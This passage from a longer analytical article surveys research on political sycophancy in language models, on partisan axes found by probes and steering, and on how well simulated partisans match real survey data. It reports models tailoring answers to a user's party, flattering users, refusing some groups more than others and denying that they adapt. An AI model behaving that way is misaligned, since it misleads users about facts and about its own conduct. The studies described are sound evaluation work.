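The researchers then assigned five of the models a political persona of their own, from the left, centre or right of the typology, and repeated all four conditions. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the answers' positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's signals moved them. A model with a conservative persona started further right, but users moved it about as far as before. A developer therefore can't make a chatbot resist its users' politics just by giving it a political persona.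 The result also counts against role-play as the main explanation for the user's influence. If a model were playing the user, an explicit instruction to play someone else should have removed the effect, but the user's identity still accounted for 4% to 15% of the variation in position.

### How well the experiment isolates the signals

The identity condition also includes political opinions. The profile of Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions strong support for Donald Trump, restrictive views on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy. Military spending is one of the 30 policy areas, so part of the shift on those questions is agreement with a view already in the prompt. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much models infer from a label alone.

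Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested what models infer from user biographies that stated an ideology, race, gender, age and level of education but no opinions on issues, which left less for the models to repeat. In the eight models they analysed, ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variation that the other attributes did not explain, while no other attribute explained more than 2%. The models seem to respond mainly to declared politics. Race also helps predict how Americans vote, so a model that readily guessed politics from any attribute should have reacted more to race.

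The position of the signals is another possible confounder. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* put identity in the system prompt and opinion in the user's message, so a model that gives more weight to system prompts would look more susceptible to identity. To check this, the researchers used 30 news items and moved the profile into the user's message for Qwen3-32B, a model more susceptible to identity, and the opinion into the system prompt for Llama-3.3-70B. Both effects remained statistically significant (p < 0.001).

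So neither effect depends entirely on the signal's position. But the researchers tested each model only with the signal that moves it more, and they reported significance levels but not the sizes of the shifts. To show that the contrast between models holds regardless of position, they would need to test each model with both signals in both positions. The check also did not include Kimi, the most extreme case.

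A more serious problem is that adding the identity also changed the opinion's wording. The interaction formula assumes that the opinion stays the same, but the opinion-only texts conceal who is speaking, while the texts in the combined condition use the voice of the user's group.

At least one of the combined texts argues for the wrong side. In a published example, a member of the Outsider Left is supposed to argue the right-leaning side on parental leave but ends by asking for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". Annotators confirmed the intended side of ten sampled opinion-only texts, but the researchers report no such check for the combined ones. This weakens their most striking result about conflicting signals. When a Committed Conservative gave a supposedly left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. The researchers interpret this as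 identity outweighing opinion. But if GPT-4.1 also failed to make some of the conservative's opinions left-leaning, the opinions themselves may have caused part of the shift.

Two of the three judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B, were also among the 13 tested models, so they scored their own answers. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant bias, but a judge that scored its own conservative arguments as neutral would still underestimate its own shifts. Comparisons between individual models are least reliable in the combined condition, where the judges agreed least, with correlations between pairs as low as 0.38. On 100 answers from that condition, the judges' average correlated at 0.63 with the average of three human raters.

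The minimum-wage prompt set above can avoid most of these problems. After the identity statement, the tester adds either "I think the federal minimum wage should be $15 an hour" or "I think the federal minimum wage should stay below $15 an hour", using the same words with and without a label. Three identities (none, Republican, Democrat) and three opinions (none, for, against) make nine prompts, all in the user's message. The most informative prompts are those in which a Republican supports the increase or a Democrat opposes it, because inference and role-play predict different answers to them.

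### Knowing a user's politics without acting on it

Users often reveal their politics without naming a party. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) studied this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In the abortion conversations, the user gradually revealed a position, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The user next asked the system to place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal, and then asked about access to guns.

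All six systems ranked the users correctly by ideology, but only Grok 4.3's answers on guns shifted with the user's views on abortion. Gemma 4 refused to take a position on guns. The systems had written down an estimate of the user's ideology just before the question about guns, which should have made the estimate easier to act on. Inferring a user's politics is therefore not enough to shift a system's answers.

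How far the systems agreed with a stated view depended on the topic. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. All six systems moved towards the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, four of them gave nearly identical answers to the most sceptical and the most accepting users, and none of the six softened its condemnation of Nazism for a sympathetic user. Timoneda concludes that the systems can adapt to users on any topic, but that training or other safeguards suppress this on some topics. The users stated views rather than labels, so the experiment can't show whether "I am a Republican" would have as little effect on those topics.

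### Whether the measured position belongs to the model

A model's answers to a political test may depend on who is asking, even when the asker gives no identity. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that such tests measure a model's adaptation to an imagined asker as well as any lean of its own. Their main evidence is that the models' answers shifted far to the right when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half. Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models typically took an unidentified asker to be a researcher who would want the Democratic-leaning answer.

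The shift shows that a baseline score is a poor guide to what a conservative user will see. The evidence that the baseline lean comes from an imagined asker is weaker. On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel replaced the unnamed asker with "an ordinary American", a student or a retiree, and measured how far the answers were from those of Democrats on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the distance changed by +0.04 for the ordinary American, −0.01 for the student and +0.03 for the retiree, compared with +0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined academic, a retiree should have made more difference. Of the models, GPT-5 moved the most, by 0.14 for the ordinary American.

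The models also rated the unnamed asker's ideology at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint of 4. A left-leaning model might predict that other people want the answer it would give anyway, which could also explain why the models predicted that the asker wanted a Democratic-leaning answer.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that role-play probably contributes to the shift but reject it as the only cause. They argue that if the models were just following an instruction to sound conservative, those with the strongest left lean should have resisted most, yet those models moved furthest. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because if every model obeyed and gave the same standard conservative answers, the ones that started furthest left would also have moved furthest. A better test would tell the model explicitly to answer as itself, or vary whether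 the user or the model holds the identity, although Batzner and colleagues found little difference between "I am" and "You are". Measurements inside the model might also help.

A single average can hide a large change in how a model treats different users. Timoneda put the same questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals counted as the midpoint of 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72. But among answers in which Grok took a position, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7, while Grok continued to side with conservatives. A political test should therefore report results for several kinds of user, along with how often the model answered each kind.

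### Personalisation or stereotyping

Adapting to a user's politics can be useful. An assistant might explain a carbon tax to a conservative in terms of market prices and to a liberal in terms of pollution, without changing any facts or its overall assessment. A party label is also evidence of a user's ideology, since most Republicans call themselves conservative.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how models adapt to real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions. The researchers then asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without each student's chat history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation reflected their own political views.

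The history alone made no significant difference to the rating, but accurate inference did. When a model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, the rating was about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than when it had inferred nothing. This better served a student who wanted a policy they could support, but a student who wanted to know what the government could do got a narrower selection and had no way of noticing.

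Personalisation can also make models flatter the user. Jain and colleagues had models advise on personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. When the researchers added a stored profile of the user, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so this side effect is avoidable.

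Adapting answers to users is hardest to justify when the model knows only their political label. A model that gives every Republican the conservative answer misjudges many moderates. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* calls this stereotyping, even when the model is right about the group, because it substitutes the group's average view for the individual's own. The researchers distinguish this stereotyping from prejudice but warn that accurate guesses can still create echo chambers.

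Users also have little chance to object, because they see only their own version of an answer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models deny adapting to a user's identity when asked. Models can even answer some users and refuse others. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Timoneda points out that neither the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

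Jain and colleagues suggest that a model should recognise a user's political views but also introduce alternatives where appropriate. What is appropriate depends largely on the request. A user who asks "Which of these policies would I probably like?" needs an answer that takes their politics into account, unlike one who asks "Would this policy raise unemployment?" or says "I would like your own view". A tester can send a model all three requests, with the user identifying as a Republican in some prompts and a Democrat in others. If the answers differ by party only for the first request, the model is personalising where the user asked for it. If they also differ for the second or third, it is changing its account of the facts or its stated view to suit the user.

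## Testing for a representation of party inside the model

Prompts and answers alone are not enough to show how a party label changes an answer. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine the calculations between prompt and answer. These might contain something like a party axis, and "I am a Republican" might change answers by shifting the model's internal state along it.

### Hidden states, probes and interventions

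A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The numbers a model calculates while processing text are its *activations*.

A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts something about a text from a hidden state $h$. To build one for party, a researcher records the hidden states for texts by known Republicans and Democrats and fits a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. The score, $s=h\cdot w$, is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and it is higher for Republican texts. The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of possible hidden states.

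One axis can mix several things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from only a few of them. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and judge what those texts have in common.

An *intervention* changes the hidden state while the model is running, and the later layers use the changed state. *Ablation* removes the part of the state that lies along the axis, and *amplification* pushes the state further along it. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the axis is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Ablation subtracts 2.2 times the axis and leaves (0.24, −0.32), whose score is zero.

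A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains information about party, which the model may never use. Finding this information is unsurprising, since a tweet's words often reveal its author's party. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with a floor, the accuracy achievable from simple inputs such as the text itself. When Garg made this comparison for four influential probing studies, one of them about users' demographics, the text largely explained some of the results.

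An intervention is stronger evidence because it tests whether the model uses the representation. If changing only the position on the axis changes the answer, the later layers must respond to that position. A large push in any direction might also disturb the text, so the test needs an equally large push in a random direction as a control.

### A partisan axis in Llama 3.1 8B

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a party axis in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 labelled tweets by sitting members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023. When Tam asked the model directly for each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

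Tam then trained a probe at every layer. Probes on the earliest layers did little better than chance. The signal grew through the middle of the network and was strong and stable from layer 14 onwards. Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the axis was clear by that point and enough layers remained for a change there to affect the generated text.

At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.945. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tweets held out from training, the AUC was 0.935.

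The other statistic, Cohen's d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The average score was 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones, with standard deviations of 0.097 and 0.073, which gives a d of about 1.94. The groups still overlap enough that, if both sets of scores formed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify about one tweet in six.

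Tam argues that the gap between the model's 64.4% accuracy and the probe's AUC of 0.945 shows that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. But accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the probe was trained on a huge set of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any. The probe may also have learned to recognise individual politicians. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and a probe trained on earlier examples could label the next one correctly without any general representation of party. Putting all of a politician's tweets in either the training set or the test set would prevent this, but Tam does not mention doing so and gives no baseline based on the tweets' words alone.

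The sparse autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active for any one tweet. A probe using only these features reached an AUC of 0.911, so they captured most of the partisan signal at layer 18. Of the ten features with the most weight, five had recognisable political content. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement and energy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. For each of these two features, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one party. Another top-ten feature responded to angry rhetoric from both sides.

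### Removing and amplifying the axis

Tam next had the model complete 150 political prompts while ablating the axis or pushing the hidden state along it by 15% to 30% of its length. The table summarises four of the published examples.

| Prompt | Axis removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would ... | Reduce doctors' autonomy | Give every American full coverage | Be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
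| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would ... | Help low-paid workers but risk some jobs | Raise pay for about 41 million workers | Cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would ... | Cause a public health crisis | Be "reckless" | Raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be ... | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat" to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though a court of 13 would be constitutional |

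The pushes had the expected effect on the first two prompts, but not on the Obamacare and Supreme Court prompts. On Obamacare, both pushes produced arguments against repeal. On the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced the clearer attack on a plan associated with Democrats. Ablation didn't reliably produce neutral text either, as the Medicare example shows. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread across its weights, partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may rebuild the signal.

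Answers to some prompts with no explicit politics also changed. Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. The pushes also led it to invent quotations from real public figures, often ones who suited the chosen side.

These examples show that the axis can affect political text, but not how reliably. Tam does not report how many of the 150 completions moved in the intended direction, or what a push of the same size in a random direction would have done. In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam acknowledges that amplification sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

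The follow-up also shows that the score measures more than party. The instruction-tuned model averaged 0.169 on 84 new prompts, which is on the Republican side of the axis, although Tam judged its answers balanced. The feature that contributed most to the score responded to formal text with numbered points and citations, a format more common in the Republican tweets. A prompt could therefore raise the score just by making the answer more formal.

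The scale's zero point is uncertain too. Tam attributes 0.114 of the 0.169 to the average position of congressional tweets, but the averages reported for the two parties would put that position near zero. Differences between prompts are safer to interpret than the scores themselves.

Tam also amplified individual features. On a prompt about federal diversity programmes, amplifying the anti-administration feature made the base model call them "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model still wrote a balanced description. The five political features were inactive in the instruction-tuned model on all 84 prompts. Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between partisan features and the text, but this can be true only of single features at these strengths, because pushing along the whole axis changed the same model's text in the earlier study. None of the 84 prompts contained an identity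 statement, so the results do not show whether "I am a Republican" would activate the five features.

### An axis from lawmakers' names

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had already found a similar axis by a different method. They asked three models, Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Vicuna-7b, to generate a statement by each of 552 national politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on voting records. The probes used the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

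The best head in each model gave a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Non-linear probes did no better overall, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

Party alone could produce much of the 0.85 correlation. In a Congress with two parties of equal size whose scores don't overlap, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach 0.75. Raising that to 0.85 would take a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. Neither DW-NOMINATE nor an axis based on it can therefore cleanly separate "Republican" from "conservative".

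A test on news outlets is better evidence of a general political axis, because outlets have no party membership or voting record. The same probes, without retraining, produced predictions that correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of 400 outlets' political slant.

Kim and colleagues also pushed the models along the axis while the models wrote short essays on nine issues. Larger pushes to the right produced more conservative essays, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. GPT-4o rated the essays, and its ratings closely matched those of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither.

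Both research projects found that a linear probe can read political position from the middle layers and that steering along the resulting direction can change the text. They used different models, texts and parts of the network, and nobody has compared the two axes directly. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, comes closest by applying the method based on lawmakers' names to Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied. When Zhang asked the steered model whether statements were liberal or conservative, the direction of the effect depended on how many attention heads were changed. The correlation between steering and the labels was 0.88 with 8 heads, −0.55 with 32 and 0.94 with 64. The effects of steering along an axis in this model may therefore be hard to predict, even when the axis is easy to find.

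### From a politician's tweet to a voter's label

The experiments in *The Amplifying Mirror* do not establish its conclusion that the model infers a user's politics and answers accordingly. The tweets came from politicians, and the test prompts contained no information about the user. The model could represent a politician's tweet, which is an example of partisan writing, differently from "I am a Republican," which is a fact about a user who may write nothing like a politician.

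There is some evidence that a short label can evoke associations found in partisan writing. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave eight models the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican" or its liberal Democratic counterpart. They measured how 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, lined up with one another under each instruction. They also trained simple word models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two personas resembled the differences between the two sets of texts, with an average correlation of 0.64.

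The same study suggests that a label can change how the model's internal axes relate to each other, as well as the model's position along them. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis. Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and under the conservative persona the relationship reversed (0.79). Three morality probes trained without a persona rated typical conservative positions as acceptable with a median probability of 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. A party probe trained on tweets might become similarly unreliable when the prompt contains a party label.

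### The missing experiment

The direct test would measure whether the party label shifts the model's activations along the axis, then block that shift and check whether the answers still change.

For the first half, the tester trains a party probe on text with the party names removed. They then run the minimum-wage question with the baseline prompt, "I am a Republican", "I am a Democrat" and "I am a swimmer", and record the probe's score just before the answer begins. The Republican statement should raise the score and the Democratic one should lower it, both by more than the swimmer statement changes it. "My neighbour is a Republican" is another useful control, because if it raises the score as much as "I am a Republican" does, the probe may be responding to the word rather than to the user's identity.

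For the second half, the tester holds the score at its baseline value while the model answers. If $s_0$ is the baseline score and the axis $w$ has length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h'=h+(s_0-h\cdot w)\,w.$$

The tester has to do this at every token from the identity statement onwards and in every layer from 18 up, with a separate probe for each layer. Otherwise, a later layer could recover the party from the hidden state of the word "Republican".

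Suppose the partisan spread is normally 65 points. If it falls to 25 with the party axis blocked but only to 63 with a random direction blocked, much of the label's effect depends on the axis. If it stays near 65 in both cases, the model may not rely on the axis, or it may produce the same answers another way when the axis is blocked. The tester should also check that blocking the axis doesn't damage answers to non-political questions.

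A third step would be to push the baseline hidden state by exactly the amount the label moved it. If the answers then shift as they do with the label, that movement is enough to produce the effect. Published interventions often use much larger pushes. In *The Neutral Mask*, the weakest push along the whole axis changed the score by 6.00, while the reported averages for Republican and Democratic tweets differ by only 0.17.

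Even a clear result would not show whether the model is inferring something about the user or playing a role, because both could work through the same axis. Telling them apart would still require behavioural comparisons.

### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run the whole experiment, but in *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the first half with seven models and surveys from six national elections. They used probes trained on parties' policy positions to find directions inside each model that make a party's name more or less likely to appear. They then measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated these directions. The descriptions included age, education, ideology and views on immigration, but not party identification.

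In many cases, the activations matched the voting patterns in surveys better than the models' own predictions did. Strengthening the directions also made party names more likely after non-political questions, such as which ice cream flavour a person would order. Random directions of equal size had no significant effect. However, that test measured the likelihood of party names, not changes in opinion, and Ball and colleagues did not block the directions to see whether a description lost its influence.

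Zhang asked three models "As a [LIBERAL/CONSERVATIVE], who would you most likely vote for", with Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the options, while pushing the models along the axis. With the liberal label, all three chose Biden however hard Zhang pushed. With the conservative label, pushing right moved two models slightly towards Trump but made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden.

Zhang offers two explanations. Vote choice may depend on other representations, such as what the model associates with each candidate, or the label may already have moved the model so far along the axis that a further push makes little difference. Blocking the axis would help to distinguish them, because the label should lose much of its effect only under the second. The test should also use a policy question, because the vote can almost be inferred from an ideological label.

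Tam's model is small enough for the whole experiment to run on one powerful graphics processor. The results might not apply to larger models, which could represent party across more directions or layers. Outside researchers can't access the hidden states of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so only the developers could run the test on those models.

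## Comparing generated partisans with real ones

Experiments on prompts and hidden states can show why a model's simulated Republicans answer differently from its simulated Democrats. Testing whether real Republicans and Democrats differ in the same way requires a survey that asked people the same question. "The model matches the survey" can mean at least six different things, and a model can pass one comparison and badly fail another.

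### Six comparisons

The table lists the comparisons roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Comparison | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Topline | The percentage of the whole sample that supports a policy |
| Subgroup average | The percentage within each party |
| Gap between parties | The difference between the two parties' percentages |
| Variation within a party | How widely members' answers differ |
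| Relations between variables | Which opinions and characteristics go together |
| Individual | Each person's own answer |

In the invented minimum-wage example, the model supported a higher wage in 85% of answers under the Democratic prompt and 20% under the Republican one. Suppose a survey finds 70% support among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. If the parties are equally large, overall support is 52.5% in both the generated answers and the survey, even though the generated figure for each party is off by 15 points. The match also depends on the mix of parties. In a state where 60% of these partisans are Republicans, the generated average would be 46% and the survey average 49%.

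A model can reproduce the gap between two parties while getting both averages wrong. If real support for a policy is 70% in one party and 35% in the other, generated figures of 80% and 45% would match the 35-point gap, but each would be 10 points too high. A model can also match a group's average with none of the variation within the group, for example by giving every independent a mild centrist opinion.

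A model can match the share of real partisans who hold each opinion but still get wrong how often the same person holds both. If 35% of Republicans support a higher minimum wage and 35% support a carbon tax, the share who support both could be anything from 0% to 35%.

Accuracy about individuals can conflict with accuracy about the group. Suppose nothing in the prompt distinguishes the 70% of Democrats who support the increase from the 30% who don't. Answering "support" for all of them matches 70% of individuals but makes the party look unanimous. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions gives the right distribution but matches only 58% of individuals (0.7² + 0.3²). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that improve agreement with individual respondents can worsen the fit to the distribution. A high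 individual score may also only mean that the question was easy, as when GPT-3 predicted votes that party identification nearly determined.

### The exaggeration ratio

The exaggeration ratio compares the partisan spread in the generated answers with the gap in the survey:

$$\text{exaggeration ratio}=\frac{85-20}{70-35}=\frac{65}{35}\approx1.86.$$

A ratio of 1 means the generated gap between the parties matches the real one. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model understates the gap, and a negative ratio means it reverses the parties' positions.

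The survey's sampling error affects the ratio too. With 200 generated answers per prompt and 400 survey respondents per party, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.3. Most of that uncertainty comes from the survey, so generating more answers would narrow the interval only a little.

The ratio is unreliable when the real gap is small. If the parties differ by 2 points and the model puts them 6 points apart, the ratio is 3 but the error is only 4 points. A tester should report both gaps in points alongside the ratio. For a set of questions, dividing the total generated gap by the total real gap is better than averaging the separate ratios, because one question with a tiny real gap could dominate the average.

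Even a modest exaggeration ratio can make party seem much more important than it is. With two equally large parties, the variance that party accounts for is the square of half the gap between them. In the survey this is 0.175², or 12% of the total variance in answers, and in the generated data it is 0.325², or 42%. Party therefore appears about 3.4 times as important in the generated data as in the survey, which is the square of the exaggeration ratio.

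### ChatGPT's partisans and the ANES

A well-known early comparison used the ChatGPT models of 2023, so its figures are dated. *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) documents its prompts and additional results. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the party, ideology, interest in politics and demographic details of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES. For each person, the model rated social and political groups 30 times on a *feeling thermometer*, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers compared its ratings of 11 groups with the respondents' own.

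The overall generated averages were close to the ANES averages. Each fell within one standard deviation, but that is a lenient standard because a standard deviation was roughly 20 points. The errors were larger when the researchers separated the parties. Generated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

The ratings also varied too little. Their standard deviations averaged only 40% of those in the ANES, even with the temperature set to 1. Researchers who use generated data to plan a survey could therefore survey too few people. For a 99% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties has risen since 2012, ChatGPT's figures imply a sample of 33 partisans, while the ANES figures imply about 300.

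The researchers compared the relations between variables using regression, which estimates how a rating changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Of the coefficients from the generated data, 48% differed significantly from their ANES counterparts, and about a third of those had the opposite sign, so roughly one coefficient in seven would have led a researcher to the reverse conclusion. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate, while party had too strong an effect in the generated data.

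The results also changed over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, before and after OpenAI updated the model. In July, 48% of the ratings were higher than in April and 27% were lower, with some differences as large as 50 points. Within each party, the April and July ratings were almost uncorrelated. The two runs agreed overall mainly because both separated Democrats from Republicans.

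The supplement also claims that the April data exaggerated hostility between political camps, described as the gap between ratings of Democrats and ratings of Republicans, by a factor of about 6.5. This can't be the usual gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and of the other one. That gap is about 55 points among ANES partisans in the study's own figures, and 6.5 times 55 is far more than a 100-point scale allows. With the later, more detailed prompt, the gap was about 60 points, only 1.1 times the ANES gap.

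The researchers dropped exaggerated hostility as a main result because it varied with the prompt, the persona and the group the model was rating. The exaggeration shrank when they described the persona with "I am" instead of "You are", but the answers became less accurate for every group except liberals and Muslims.

### The survey average as the baseline to beat

The simplest estimate of a group's opinion is the survey's overall average, which requires no model and no knowledge of the group. If a model's answer for the group is less accurate than that average, naming the group in the prompt has added nothing useful.

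In the minimum-wage example, the average of 52.5% is off by 17.5 points for each party, while the model is off by 15. The model's separate party estimates therefore reduce the error by only 2.5 points. If the topline is right and the parties are equally large, the average is off by half the real gap between the parties, and the model is off by half the difference between its gap and the real one. The average is therefore more accurate than the model once the exaggeration ratio exceeds 2.

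Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, applied this baseline to three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Overall, their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or understated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. (Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, likewise reports exaggerated differences between demographic groups.)

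Ratto's groups don't include political parties, so the finding doesn't show that models would estimate Republicans' opinions less accurately than the overall average does. Men and women often have similar opinions, so the overall average is already a good estimate for both. Democrats and Republicans are much further apart on many questions, which makes the average easier to beat.

In *Population Fidelity* (2026), many models came close to the answers of small demographic groups, but a baseline that gave every group the same central answer was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 combinations of model run and answer format. The models were accurate mainly because most groups' answers were close to the centre, and they rarely recovered how the groups differed.

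Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested the same baseline on parties. They asked 16 models to estimate what percentage of a group chose each answer, without role-playing a member. They expressed accuracy as a sample size, so an estimate is "worth" 11 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 11 members of the group. The questions about parties came from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training.

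The real overall result predicted a party's answers as accurately as a sample of 11 respondents from that party would, with a typical error of about 15 points on a question that splits 60% to 40%. Nine models did better and seven did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, matched a sample of 35 (about 8 points). In a related set of weekly polls, the overall result matched a sample of 179 for broad groups such as men and women, while the best model matched a sample of 34. Current models can therefore be more accurate than the overall result for parties but less accurate for demographic groups, which fits Ratto's result.

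Adding the poll's real topline to the prompt made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for parties as accurate as a sample of 128 respondents, up from 35, which cuts the typical error to about 4 points. Bang and colleagues achieved much of this gain with simple arithmetic. They added the model's predicted difference between the party and the public to the real topline, and the result was as accurate as a sample of 99 respondents. This works when the model makes similar errors about the party and the public, because those errors cancel. It would not change the estimate in the minimum-wage example, where the model's topline is already right and the whole error is in the predicted difference.

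### Giving each persona its own disagreements

Some of the same researchers measured the exaggeration ratio directly, along with variation and relations between opinions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the party, ideology and demographics of respondents to three US surveys, then had the models answer for them. The table shows results for an online survey of 622 people with 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. Each figure is the generated result divided by the human one.

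| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated topics | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

The first row is the exaggeration ratio. The last row shows that the liberals and conservatives generated by the models took their own side's position on nearly every issue. Most real people are less consistent, and political scientists have long found that those who are consistent tend to be people who follow politics closely.

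GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all 14 questions at once, which may have encouraged consistency. Some of the exaggeration may also be due to the age of the survey, which comes from a study published in 2018. If the parties have moved apart since then, a model that reproduced today's party differences would look exaggerated by comparison. The ratios were lower on the 2024 General Social Survey, at 1.39 for Qwen and 1.56 for Gemma, but that survey also asked different questions.

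Raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid stereotypes weakens the excessive correlations, but mostly by making each persona's answers more random. When respondents answered the survey again after ten days, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. With these remedies, 15% to 18% of Qwen's answers crossed the midpoint between two draws for the same persona.

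Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona stable differences from its party. They specified its interest in politics, how important it found six values such as tradition and security, and its position on each topic. On climate, for instance, a persona might be "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics". They drew these traits at random, without looking at the real person's answers, and gave more deviations to personas with little interest in politics. They then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the results to match the real percentages within each party.

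With Qwen, the new personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate. Their correlations between unrelated topics were 1.10 times the human level, compared with 1.66 for ordinary personas adjusted to be about equally consistent. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead of political traits did not produce the same improvement, so longer descriptions alone do not explain it.

However, the gap between the parties is accurate only because the researchers supplied the real percentages for each party. The method can't show what Republicans think unless someone asks them first. Once the averages are known, it helps with the harder comparisons of variation and relations between opinions.

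Even there, the errors remain larger than those between two samples of people. With GPT-6.1-Sol, telling the model that people often hold mixed views produced more realistic correlations than the new personas did, when both used the real party percentages. The personas also overreacted to news. In an experiment on how news stories frame an issue, real people's answers moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, while the answers of Qwen's ordinary personas moved by 0.64 and those of the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

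Another approach is to train the model further on survey data. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), training for particular demographic groups brought the percentages on individual questions closer to those of real people, but the models still failed to reproduce how people's opinions correlate across questions.

### Longer life stories

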